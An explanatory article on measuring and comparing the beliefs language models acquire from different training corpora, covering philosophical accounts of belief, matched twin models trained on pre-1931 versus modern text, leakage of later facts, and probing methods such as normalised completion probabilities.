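# Comparing the Beliefs That Language Models Acquire from Different Training Corpora

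## What does it mean for a model to acquire a belief from text?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a large collection of writing, which is the source of most of what the model can produce about medicine, history or geography. If one model learned from nineteenth-century medical journals and another of the same design learned from the modern web, they will finish a sentence about the cause of a fever differently, and it is natural to say that they believe different things. Researchers try to find such differences by putting the same questions to both models, by examining the numbers inside them, and by looking for internal features that only one of them has. This work presupposes some view of what it means for a text predictor to believe something, and philosophers disagree about that.

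### From corpus to prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During training, it receives the opening of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that define the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the aim with the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "aardvark".

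A network with only this training is a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by having people rate its answers and then adjusting the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. An assistant's apparent opinions therefore come from both the corpus and the raters, so anyone who wants to study the corpus alone has reason to prefer the base model.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text, added up token by token:

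$$S(t_1,\dots,t_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 adds ten. Dividing the total number of bits by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte, which can be compared across texts of different lengths.

The network turns each token into a vector of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then processes each token's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. The network predicts the next word using only the last token's vector at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction must reach that vector.

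Researchers can also use an activation intervention, in which they overwrite an activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a classic example from 2017. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value tracked the sentiment of the review. When they fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The intervention showed that the network used the neuron, which the correlation alone could not have shown.

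### Two models and a fever

In an invented example, base model A is trained only on text from before 1880, and base model B is trained on the modern web. According to *History of the discovery of the malaria parasites and their vectors*, people blamed malarial fevers on miasmas, foul vapours rising from swamps, for over 2,500 years. A's corpus predates the discoveries that showed the real cause. Alphonse Laveran discovered the parasite in 1880, Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes carry bird malaria, and Italian scientists including Giovanni Battista Grassi then showed the same for human malaria.

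Old texts do not all agree on the cause of malaria. *Global Fight against Malaria* reports that Giovanni Maria Lancisi suggested a link with mosquitoes in 1717. *Selections and Abstracts*, a medical digest of 1899, credits a writer named Crawford with an 1807 paper on the "mosquital origin" of the disease, an idea nobody seriously took up again until 1883. The word "malaria" also makes old texts harder to interpret. *Etymologia* (2006) explains that it is Italian for "bad air", so an old sentence linking malaria to bad air is close to a tautology.

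Suppose someone now claims that A believes that bad air causes malaria. The claim could mean at least four things.

- A predicts such sentences. After "The cause of malaria is", it puts high probability on "bad air", and its surprisal at the whole sentence is low.
- A represents what an author of the time would write. Its activations register that the text comes from, say, a physician of 1850, and that such physicians blame the marshes.
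- A treats the claim as true in its own reasoning. Given a question about where to build a barracks, it recommends high ground away from the swamp, although the question did not mention malaria or its cause.
- A's internal state encodes the claim as true. When A processes the sentence, its activations resemble those for "Rome is in Italy" more than those for "Rome is in Sweden".

Given the first page of a treatise dated 1850, Model B should also predict miasmas, because that is how such treatises continue. This would show that B can predict the sentence and represent the author, but not that B itself has the wrong theory of malaria. It is harder to separate A's beliefs from those of the authors it represents, because every author in its corpus lived before 1880 and A has no later view to draw on. The best one can do is vary the author (a sceptical physician, a novelist, a farmer) and check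 whether A's continuations still treat marsh air as the cause of malaria.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps even when asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment. In a network, the weights would hold the dispositional beliefs and the activations the occurrent ones. While model A continues a soup recipe, its belief about malaria is only in the weights, so a researcher who wants to read that belief from the activations has to prompt the model about malaria first.

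### Four criteria, and a corpus that was wrong

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. They had in mind large models trained on text from across the internet, and the requirements are somewhat harder to apply to model A.

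Accuracy requires the representation to be correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If beliefs help to explain a model's success, they should mostly be true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but decided against it because reasonableness is hard to test and explains less. For A, however, a false belief can contribute to success. A's task is to predict text from before 1880, and the miasma theory helps it do so. Correcting its view of malaria would make its predictions of its own corpus worse. Herrmann and Levinstein concede in a footnote that models with specially curated or synthetic training data might form quite inaccurate beliefs, and that reasonableness may be the better test for those models.

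The accuracy criterion is still usable if it is restricted to suitable questions, as it was always meant to be. An interpreter of an unknown language similarly starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. For A and B, the suitable questions are anchor statements that both corpora agree are true, such as "Rome is in Italy" and "fire burns". One calibrates the measure on these statements in each model and only then applies it to malaria. If the measure then indicates that A believes miasma causes malaria, that result does not count against the measure.

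Even on good anchors, a probe's high accuracy does not show that it has found a belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and reported high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

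Coherence requires consistent verdicts across negations, paraphrases and logical combinations. If A's representation marks "bad air causes malaria" as true, it should mark the denial as false, and it should give the same verdict when "ague" or "marsh fever" replaces "malaria". That substitution is worth making because "malaria" itself means "bad air", which makes the original sentence sound tautological. How much coherence to expect is less clear. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that ordinary training text contradicts itself, so a base model that captures it faithfully will too. A's corpus, which includes Lancisi and Crawford, is an example of such text. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy, because "most physicians of 1850 held this" obeys nearly the same logic as "this is true". The test therefore cannot distinguish what A believes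 from what A represents the writers in its corpus as believing.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects. A direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities should also do so for diseases. The malaria question requires uniformity because nobody can calibrate the method on the contested claim itself. The evidence for uniformity is mixed at best. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

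The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation, in a way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. A researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the answer changes to the newspaper. A researcher could test A the same way by pushing the encoding of the miasma claim towards falsehood and asking about the barracks again. If the advice about high ground stays the same, A did not use the representation, at least for that question. If only the completion of "malaria comes from bad" changes, the researcher has found a learned phrasing. Of the four criteria, this one bears most directly on whether A reasons from the claim. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody has a full account of how a large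 model arrives at its output.

### The world and the record of it

Beliefs concern single statements. A network may also contain something more structured, a world model, and Li and colleagues define this precisely. Their definition starts by keeping the world $W$ apart from the data $X$. An observation function $\alpha$ turns one into the other: cameras do it for images, and writers do it for text. The network computes an output $Y$ from $X$, and one can cut it in the middle, so that a first part $f_1$ maps the data to internal activations $Z$ and a second part $f_2$ maps those to the output. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

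$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In other words, reading the state off the network's activations gives at least approximately the same result as reading it off the world. For the Amazon reviews, $M$ is the reviewer's mood, $g$ picks out one neuron, and $\varphi$ is a human judge's verdict on the mood. Both functions have to be simple (a linear map, or a judgement that a person can make quickly), because every network would meet this condition if the functions could be arbitrarily complex.

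Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could recover $M$ directly from the data, and emergent only if no equally simple function could recover it from the output. It is causal if $M$ determines some aspect of what the network produces, which interventions can test. A world model may also be local, meaning that it holds for only some inputs, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones.

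In the case of malaria, the swamps, mosquitoes and fevers belong to $W$, and the physicians who wrote about the disease belong to $\alpha$. The physicians recorded the marsh and the season but mostly left out the mosquitoes. From their records, A could build a good model of where and when people fall ill but get the cause wrong. A would then fail the equation on the variable "what transmits the disease", because the state read from its activations would not match the state of the world. Such a systematic error does not count as a world model of malaria, though it may well count as a belief.

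However, the definition leaves the choice of $W$ to the researcher. Li and colleagues include the reviewers and their emotions in $W$. If we similarly include the physicians here, an internal variable for "this writer blames the marsh air" becomes part of an accurate world model, because the writers did blame it. The same activations can be a true model of the physicians and a false model of the disease. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) makes the related point that whether language models understand human language and whether they thereby understand the world are separate questions that need different evidence.

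### Whether to speak of belief at all

Some philosophers would object to saying that a model acquires beliefs at all. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that when we prompt a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to follow, given the statistics of a vast body of text. The same is true of a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and nothing in the model's basic operation distinguishes this fact about a novel from the fact about the Moon. On this view, a model can contain knowledge without believing anything, as an encyclopaedia does.

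Shanahan (2024) later explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he meant this as advice about words, not as metaphysics. "Belief" becomes more fitting as a system gains senses, tools and perhaps a body, because we ordinarily use the word for creatures that look, find out and change what they do. This leaves room to apply the word to many current assistants, but little room to apply it to model A, a bare text predictor, which is the kind of system he thinks it fits least.

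Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the original argument rests on an unjustified inference from what a system is trained to do to how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A text predictor might do so too.

This reply does not answer Hofweber and colleagues' objection, since they grant that models may represent the world, even through a world model. They argue that falsehood makes a belief defective but not an imagining, and that the standard for a base model's internal states is whether they help predict the training data. A's representation of miasmas is false but helps A predict that data well, so it is not defective by the only standard that applies to it, and therefore it is not a belief. They allow that post-training for truthfulness, perception, or a corpus selected for being true could change the standard.

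The argument is good, but it has an odd consequence for comparisons. Two developers could assemble the same old corpus, one because it is old and the other because he thinks it is true, and end up with identical weights. On this view, only the second developer's model might have beliefs. No experiment on the models could detect that difference, so researchers who compare A with B are not measuring belief in Hofweber and colleagues' sense.

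Other theories allow belief to be attributed more readily. Dispositionalists define belief by its connection to behaviour, and interpretationists define it by whether ascribing it makes sense of what a system does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable versions of interpretationism and narrow dispositionalism imply that language agents have beliefs, and that many imply the same of simpler systems. Representationalists hold that belief depends on having the right internal states. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

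We can compare what models believe without first deciding whether they have minds. Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", states that represent something as being so and help to explain what a system does. A system doesn't need a mind to have them, and even a thermostat does. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) took a similar approach earlier. It granted that models may not believe things as people do, and tested whether changing one belief also changed the beliefs that followed from it. In this working sense, a belief is a stable tendency to treat a statement as true, shown in predictions, activations, or both.

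Hofweber and colleagues supply one way to put a number on it, whatever their doubts about base models. Ask whether a proposition $p$ is the case, add up the probability of all affirmative replies, $as(p)$, and of all negative ones, $ds(p)$, and take

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If A assigns probability 0.30 to forms of "yes", 0.10 to forms of "no", and the rest to evasions and changes of subject, its degree of belief is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

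Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such a number predicts anything beyond the one answer. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas, which were screening patients for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. They used 16 different prompts, some asking for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which matters here because a model trained only on old text may well be weak.

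The belief also varied between runs. In the two models Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on the reasoning the model happened to generate first. "What A believes" is therefore a summary over many runs. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

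This denial matters little for comparing corpora. Even if neither A nor B has beliefs in the full sense, they still differ in what they predict, and perhaps in what they would advise about the barracks, and that difference needs explaining. Measurement is a more serious problem. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that even if models have degrees of belief, the techniques researchers use may not measure them reliably. If a measure responds to nineteenth-century phrasing, A and B will appear to disagree about malaria when they differ only in style, and defining belief differently would not correct the error.

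## How can the training text be made the only difference between two models?

If models A and B disagree about malaria, the cause may be a difference in their corpora, their sizes, the length of their training, or the rater feedback used to turn them into assistants. Researchers can attribute the disagreement to the text only if they keep everything else the same.

The simplest method, asking a single modern model to write as if the year were 1850, works badly. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such instructions do not reliably suppress what a model learned about later events. Even old spelling is hard to obtain by prompting. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), two modern Polish models continued four newspaper passages from before 1918, all of which used the old ending *-cya*. One model still wrote the newer *-cja* in about 45 per cent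 of such words, and the other in 77 per cent. The researcher therefore has to change the training itself, and there are three designs for doing that.

One way is to train two models from scratch with the same architecture and training compute, each on only its own corpus. Only this design can produce a model whose training text never mentioned the malaria parasite. It is also the most expensive design, because each corpus has to be large enough to teach a model the language as well as the facts.

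A second design starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and continues its training separately on two corpora. For example, Yakura and colleagues propose taking a model trained only on text from before 1930 and continuing two copies towards 1950, one on the real historical record and one on a record without the Second World War. Both copies would keep what they had learned before the split, which is an advantage for studying the effects of the split itself. But continued training does not reliably erase earlier knowledge, so a model trained on web text and then on Victorian medical journals would probably still retain what it had learned about mosquitoes and disease. Nearly all text from the 1940s mentions the war, so somebody would also have to construct the war-free corpus, and there is no historical record against which to check the resulting model.

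The third design trains one copy of a model on a small set of added documents and leaves the other copy unchanged. Synthetic document finetuning does this with documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. This design gives the narrowest difference in training text, but it measures the effect of a few documents on an already trained model, which may not resemble the effect of a whole corpus on an untrained one.

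| | Twins from scratch | One checkpoint, two corpora | Documents added to one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Same random numbers, if both use one seed | Same trained weights | Same trained weights |
| Tokenizer | Common or separate | Common | Common |
| Compute | Equal by choice | Equal by choice | Slightly more for the altered copy, unless the other reads neutral documents |
| Data order | Different throughout | Same up to the split | Same up to the added documents |
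| Post-training | None, or a separate run for each | None, or a separate run for each | Often complete before the documents arrive |

The tokenizer, the fixed list of words and word pieces into which a model cuts its text, is hard to choose for twin models. A shared list built from web text includes pieces for modern words, which gives both models a little information about the present. If each model has its own list, the same initial random numbers attach to different words, so using one seed no longer gives the models a common start. The order of the training data can't be matched perfectly either, but where the two corpora overlap, a developer can at least feed both models the common documents at the same steps.

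### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They used only text from before 1931 because later work is not yet in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. According to the team's model page on Hugging Face (talkie-lm), the twin has the same architecture, was trained with the same number of FLOPs (arithmetic operations), and is meant for controlled comparisons.

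On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard benchmarks. The two were similar in core language understanding and numeracy, but there was a clear gap in knowledge. Part of that gap is unfair because some questions require knowledge of things that came after 1930, such as the Moon landing. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

The other half is a problem for comparing beliefs, because talkie got more questions wrong even when a text from 1930 could in principle answer them. If talkie also gives an odd answer about malaria, that may be a belief from 1930, or talkie may have failed to learn what its texts said about malaria. Levine and colleagues suspect two causes, the subjects that old texts cover and the quality of the transcription, but they have not measured how much each contributes.

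Every page printed before 1931 has to pass through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a scanned image into text, and conventional OCR makes many errors on old print. Levine and colleagues measured how these errors affect general performance in controlled experiments, training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts and averaging the results over 63 evaluations. For the same compute, a model trained on raw OCR achieved 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer OCR systems built on modern AI models are more accurate, but they sometimes hallucinate modern facts into the transcription, and a model trained on it could then learn facts from after its period. Levine and colleagues are therefore building their own OCR system.

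Although talkie and its twin were trained with the same number of operations, they did not learn the same amount. The corpora also differ in genre. FineWeb has forums, shop pages and computer code, while talkie's corpus has patents and court judgments. A disagreement between the twins could therefore come from the period, the genre or the scanning errors. A closer control would be a third model trained on modern books, newspapers and patents with artificial scanning errors.

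Levine and colleagues also tested whether the cutoff affects talkie's predictions. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and computed talkie's surprisal at each in bits per byte. Surprisal rose after the cutoff, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This rise alone is weak evidence, because descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on old text with a modern model, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprisal rose around the cutoffs of several of the models trained on old text, but for the modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed nearly flat and was slightly lower for recent events.

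### Keeping later text out

The rise in surprisal shows that talkie lacks most knowledge from after 1930, but some leaked in. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, said he held office from 1933 to 1937 (he served until 1945), and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie called a second world war unlikely, an answer that does not reflect the leaked details.

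Such leakage can happen when a library catalogue has the wrong date for a modern book, or when an old book has a modern introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier meant to detect anachronistic word sequences, but the Roosevelt material remained.

Luo and colleagues used an earlier cutoff and stricter controls. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, for 2.59 passes over a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the tokenizer from this corpus alone. TypewriterLM still produced facts about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced both to misdated journals. A catalogue's main date for a journal can be the year the series began, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded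 in the nineteenth century can be dated to that century.

They then counted leaks by asking each model to explain events and date them, with a modern model judging the answers. Even the version of talkie tuned for conversation showed knowledge of only 0.9 per cent of the events after its cutoff, about nine out of 1,025, and never gave the correct year. But the models also did poorly on events from before their cutoffs. The base version of talkie explained and correctly dated 2.9 per cent of them, and the base version of TypewriterLM 0.9 per cent. A model that recalls so little from its own period would show few leaks even if its training text included later material, so a low leakage score is informative only for a model that scores well on its own period. TimeCapsuleLLM, the nearest real counterpart to model A, has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875.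 It leaked nothing, but it also failed to explain and date any of 394 events from before its cutoff.

Kocur instead audited the corpus before training. He collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and trained models of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on them. To find text written after 1918, he searched for words that suggested a later date, but he had to check the matches against their historical context. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the 1914 press, an encyclopaedia's "1989" was a misread 1289, and a 1908 newspaper mentioned 1968 because a loan ran until then. After ruling out such false matches, he excluded 3,733 documents, some of them duplicates, and the number containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

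He could still identify later text that had got through, mainly translations that the library had filed under the date of the original work. He estimates that it makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus, or 9 to 87 megabytes out of nearly 23 gigabytes. Even nine megabytes is as much text as several novels. Whether that matters depends on the question. A few late novels would hardly affect what a model learns about Polish grammar, but it could learn how malaria spreads from a single late encyclopaedia.

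In Kocur's tests, the boundary mostly held. When prompted for the year the Berlin Wall fell, his largest model gave 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described the union as a dynastic one. These fluent continuations are what one would hope to see from a model that has learned the words but none of the later history.

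### What post-training puts back

The examples that normally turn a base model into an assistant come from modern people or models, so they contain modern facts and manners. Levine and colleagues therefore made talkie's first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and letter-writing guides. But they then trained talkie on its own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The researchers concede that training with these modern models inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of this training answering in numbered lists like those in web articles.

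Luo and colleagues allowed modern models much less influence. Every answer in their tuning data had to consist of words from a passage printed before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", and a program discarded any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers. For the larger set of 287,860 pairs, they trained a version of TypewriterLM to write the questions. This controls vocabulary very tightly, but modern models still helped to choose which pairs to keep, so the selection can reflect modern taste.

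Under the stricter scoring, tuning raised talkie's recall of events before the cutoff from 2.9 per cent to 34.5 per cent. Most of that knowledge was presumably already in the base model's weights, but the model did not produce it in reply to a question. This complicates the preference for base models, because direct questions underestimate what they have learned. If only one of two twins has been tuned, comparing their answers measures the effect of the tuning.

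*Time Machine Experiments* shows how much can differ between models when researchers compare the ones already available. Yakura and colleagues assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern assistant, and to predict its moral judgements. People commonly think that their ancestors were more moral than people today. Those who talked with talkie gave up much of this belief, which fell by 0.79 points more on a seven-point scale than it did among those who talked with GPT-5.5.

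Yakura and colleagues do not claim that the 1930 cutoff alone changed participants' minds. The two models also differed in size, training regime, style, capability and predictability, and the participants knew which kind of model they had, so the paper attributes the effect to all the differences together. In 94 of 300 trial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the moral question without taking a side, so the researchers had to constrain it to give a verdict, which talkie did not require. For future work they recommend a closer comparison with talkie's web-trained twin, which would remove the differences in size and training budget. They also state that no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone. This is true of the twin as well, because its training text also differs from talkie's in scanning and genre.

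### Equal in what?

Levine and colleagues matched their twins on compute. For two networks of the same design, this is nearly the same as matching the number of tokens they train on. But the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. On one sample of old Polish, Kocur's tokenizer averaged 3.34 bytes per token and a modern comparison model's averaged 4.03, so with equal token counts the modern model would train on about a fifth more text.

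Two models trained on the same number of tokens can also differ in how much of their text was repeated. TypewriterLM was trained on about 140 billion tokens from a corpus of 54 billion, whereas a modern twin could have been trained on new text throughout. Kocur found that a second pass over the same text improved his models' predictions about half as much as moving to the next larger model did. Because old text is finite, this confound grows as researchers scale up. Making the modern twin repeat its corpus too would match the twins on distinct text, but makes the modern model deliberately worse.

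One could instead stop training when both models reach the same loss, meaning the same average surprisal on text they have not seen, but the result depends on which text is used. If each model is tested on its own kind of text, the old text will contain unpredictable scanning errors, so at equal loss the model trained on old text may be better at predicting the legible parts. A shared test text will suit one model more than the other. The comparison also depends on whether loss is averaged per token or per byte. Kocur's models had a higher loss on carefully transcribed literature than on scanned newspapers when he measured it per token, but a lower loss when he measured it per byte.

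The remaining option is to match the models on a skill that both should have. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, Luo and colleagues measured 49.8 per cent for talkie and 48.8 per cent for GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on web text. These scores are close, but talkie has about eight times as many parameters and scored 5 and 7 points higher on two sets of school science questions. Luo and colleagues then selected HellaSwag scenes without modern content and had Claude rewrite them in the prose of around 1800, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. On the rewritten scenes, talkie scored 52.3 per cent and GPT-2 XL 41.2 per cent, so the two models were matched on HellaSwag only when it was in modern English.

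No single match is right for every purpose. If the question is what a given budget of training on old text produces, equal compute is appropriate. To find out whether two models disagree about malaria although they are equally good at medicine, one needs a skill match on anchor statements, in wording that favours neither. I would be inclined to trust a difference only if it survived more than one of these choices — 

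a difference that vanishes under another reasonable match probably came from the match.

Kocur found a way to make the problem smaller without solving it. He scored 14 words from his period and 14 later ones, each in a sentence of old-fashioned Polish, and compared how much worse each model did on the later words:

$$I = (S_{\text{old}}^{\text{later}} - S_{\text{old}}^{\text{period}}) - (S_{\text{new}}^{\text{later}} - S_{\text{new}}^{\text{period}})$$

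Here $S$ is surprisal in bits per byte, "old" is Kocur's largest model and "new" is Bielik, a modern Polish model more than four times its size. The result was (3.947 − 0.886) − (1.263 − 1.390) = 3.188. A model that was only weaker overall should do worse on both sets of words, but Kocur's did worse on the later words and better on the period ones, so overall competence cannot explain the difference. The result also held for a pair of models of similar size. However, it only measures familiarity with words, and a model can predict the word "mosquito" well without connecting it to fever.

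### A corpus is not a population

Even if the match were perfect, so that any difference between the models came from the text, it would be wrong to read that difference as one between the people of two periods. Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving text over-represents people who could write and who had institutions to publish and preserve their work. Much less text survives from everyday speech and marginal groups. Each later step, from archiving to scanning to cleaning, leaves out more text.

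The selection can be severe. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, and nearly four fifths of Kocur's comes from a single digital library in Kraków. Kocur also discarded lines with few alphabetic words, which removed about half of the digits, so price lists and tables are scarcer in his corpus than they were in print. In his spelling data, one Lwów newspaper used *-cja* in 5 per cent of cases and another in 98 per cent. An apparent change in the language between two decades may therefore only reflect which newspaper the library kept.

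A corpus with a cutoff date also spans many periods. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade and tended to sound too modern for the nineteenth century. This is probably because publishers printed more books as time went on, so the later years dominate the corpus. The beliefs talkie acquires are some mixture of those of a century of authors, weighted towards the 1920s.

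In one attempt to check the mixture against real people, Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's usual verdicts on eight moral questions with the majority views in old Gallup polls. The two agreed on five. Polling on these topics began only after talkie's cutoff, and some of the polls date from decades later, so the comparison is little evidence of what the public thought in 1930.

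## What can be learned by asking both models the same questions?

A researcher with two reasonably well-matched models can send both the same prompts and compare their predictions, which training directly shapes. This requires no access to activations. But the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the researcher words the question and turns the answer into a number.

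### From a prompt to a number

The narrowest query fixes the possible answers in advance. The researcher takes an opening such as "The cause of malaria is", chooses one true and one false completion, and reads off the probability of each. Raw probabilities are hard to compare between models, because one model may rarely continue the opening in that way, whatever it has learned about malaria. Normalising deals with this. It applies Hofweber and colleagues' ratio for yes and no replies to a pair of completions:

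$$p = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}$$

Suppose one model gives "the bite of a mosquito" a probability of 0.012 and "bad air" 0.004, while another gives them 0.0006 and 0.0002. Both models score 0.75 because each gives the true completion three times the probability of the false one. The raw probabilities differ twentyfold because the second model gives more of its probability to other words after this opening.

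The formula cancels anything that scales both completions equally, but not a factor that affects only one of them, such as the researcher's use of "bad air" where an old corpus has "miasmata". The second model's score also rests on only 0.08 per cent of its probability, because the rest went to continuations the researcher did not list. The total probability of the listed completions is therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

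One can also score whole statements. The surprisal of a single sentence means little, because sentences differ in length and in how common their words are, so researchers can apply Kocur's double subtraction to pairs of sentences:

$$D = [S_A(\text{mosquito}) - S_A(\text{marsh})] - [S_B(\text{mosquito}) - S_B(\text{marsh})]$$

If model A needs 42 bits for "Mosquitoes cause fevers" and 30 for "Marshes cause fevers", while B needs 28 and 33, then D is 12 − (−5) = 17 bits. As in Kocur's test, a general weakness of either model roughly cancels out. D still reflects both belief and vocabulary, since A may simply have seen the word "mosquito" less often.

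In a third kind of query, the model answers the same question freely many times, and a classifier sorts the replies. This can catch answers that nobody thought to list, but any error in the classifier becomes an error in the measured belief. Survey items can be put to a model in any of these ways, and because people have answered them too, the researcher can check the model's answers against theirs.

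### Partisan corpora

Several early experiments trained copies of small models on text from opposing political camps. For *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) collected about 4.76 million tweets from supporters of each main American party, identifying supporters by the politicians they followed. They then trained one copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on each party's tweets. The tweets end on 10 April 2020, the day the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, began asking 3,080 adults to rate people and groups from 0 to 100.

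Both copies received an opening such as "Joe Biden is the", and each produced 1,000 continuations, which a classifier marked as negative, neutral or positive. The party whose copy was more positive about Biden was predicted to have rated him higher in the survey. Across the 30 people and groups tested, such predictions were right 97.33 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs. When the prompt was only the name, accuracy fell to 84.67 per cent, or almost four more errors in 30, because the model often produced tweets too short to show an attitude.

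The 97 per cent score is less impressive than it seems. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so always guessing "Democrats" would score 70 per cent. Searching the tweets for each surname and averaging the sentiment of the matches got 28 items right, without training a language model on the tweets. Between 65 and 70 per cent of the tweets that the two models wrote with the best prompt also appeared in their training data. The models were largely reproducing the corpus, which is useful for finding out what it contains but is weak evidence of a stable tendency to treat a statement as true.

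The formula can also be applied to the same models' completions of "Dr. Fauci is a". The Republican copy gave "hero" a probability of 2.13 per cent and "liar" 2.96 per cent, so its normalised score for "hero" was 0.42. The Democratic copy gave "hero" 10.36 per cent. "Liar" was not among its five most likely words and had a probability of at most 1.93 per cent, so the Democratic score was at least 0.84. Yet the survey's Republicans and Democrats differed by only 8.4 points out of 100 in their ratings of Fauci. People who tweet about a public figure may feel more strongly than the rest of their party, so comparing corpora can exaggerate a disagreement between populations.

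In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues started with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, because it had learned only from Wikipedia and books. They trained each copy on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or NPR, with an average of about 384 articles per outlet. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a blank and scored each word by dividing its probability in the trained copy by its probability in the original BERT. In a sentence about closing most businesses, the original gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188, so the word would score 1.5 if a trained copy gave it 0.282.

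Dividing by the original model's result isolates what the week of news added. This only works when both models start from the same checkpoint, so it can't be used for pairs of models trained from scratch.

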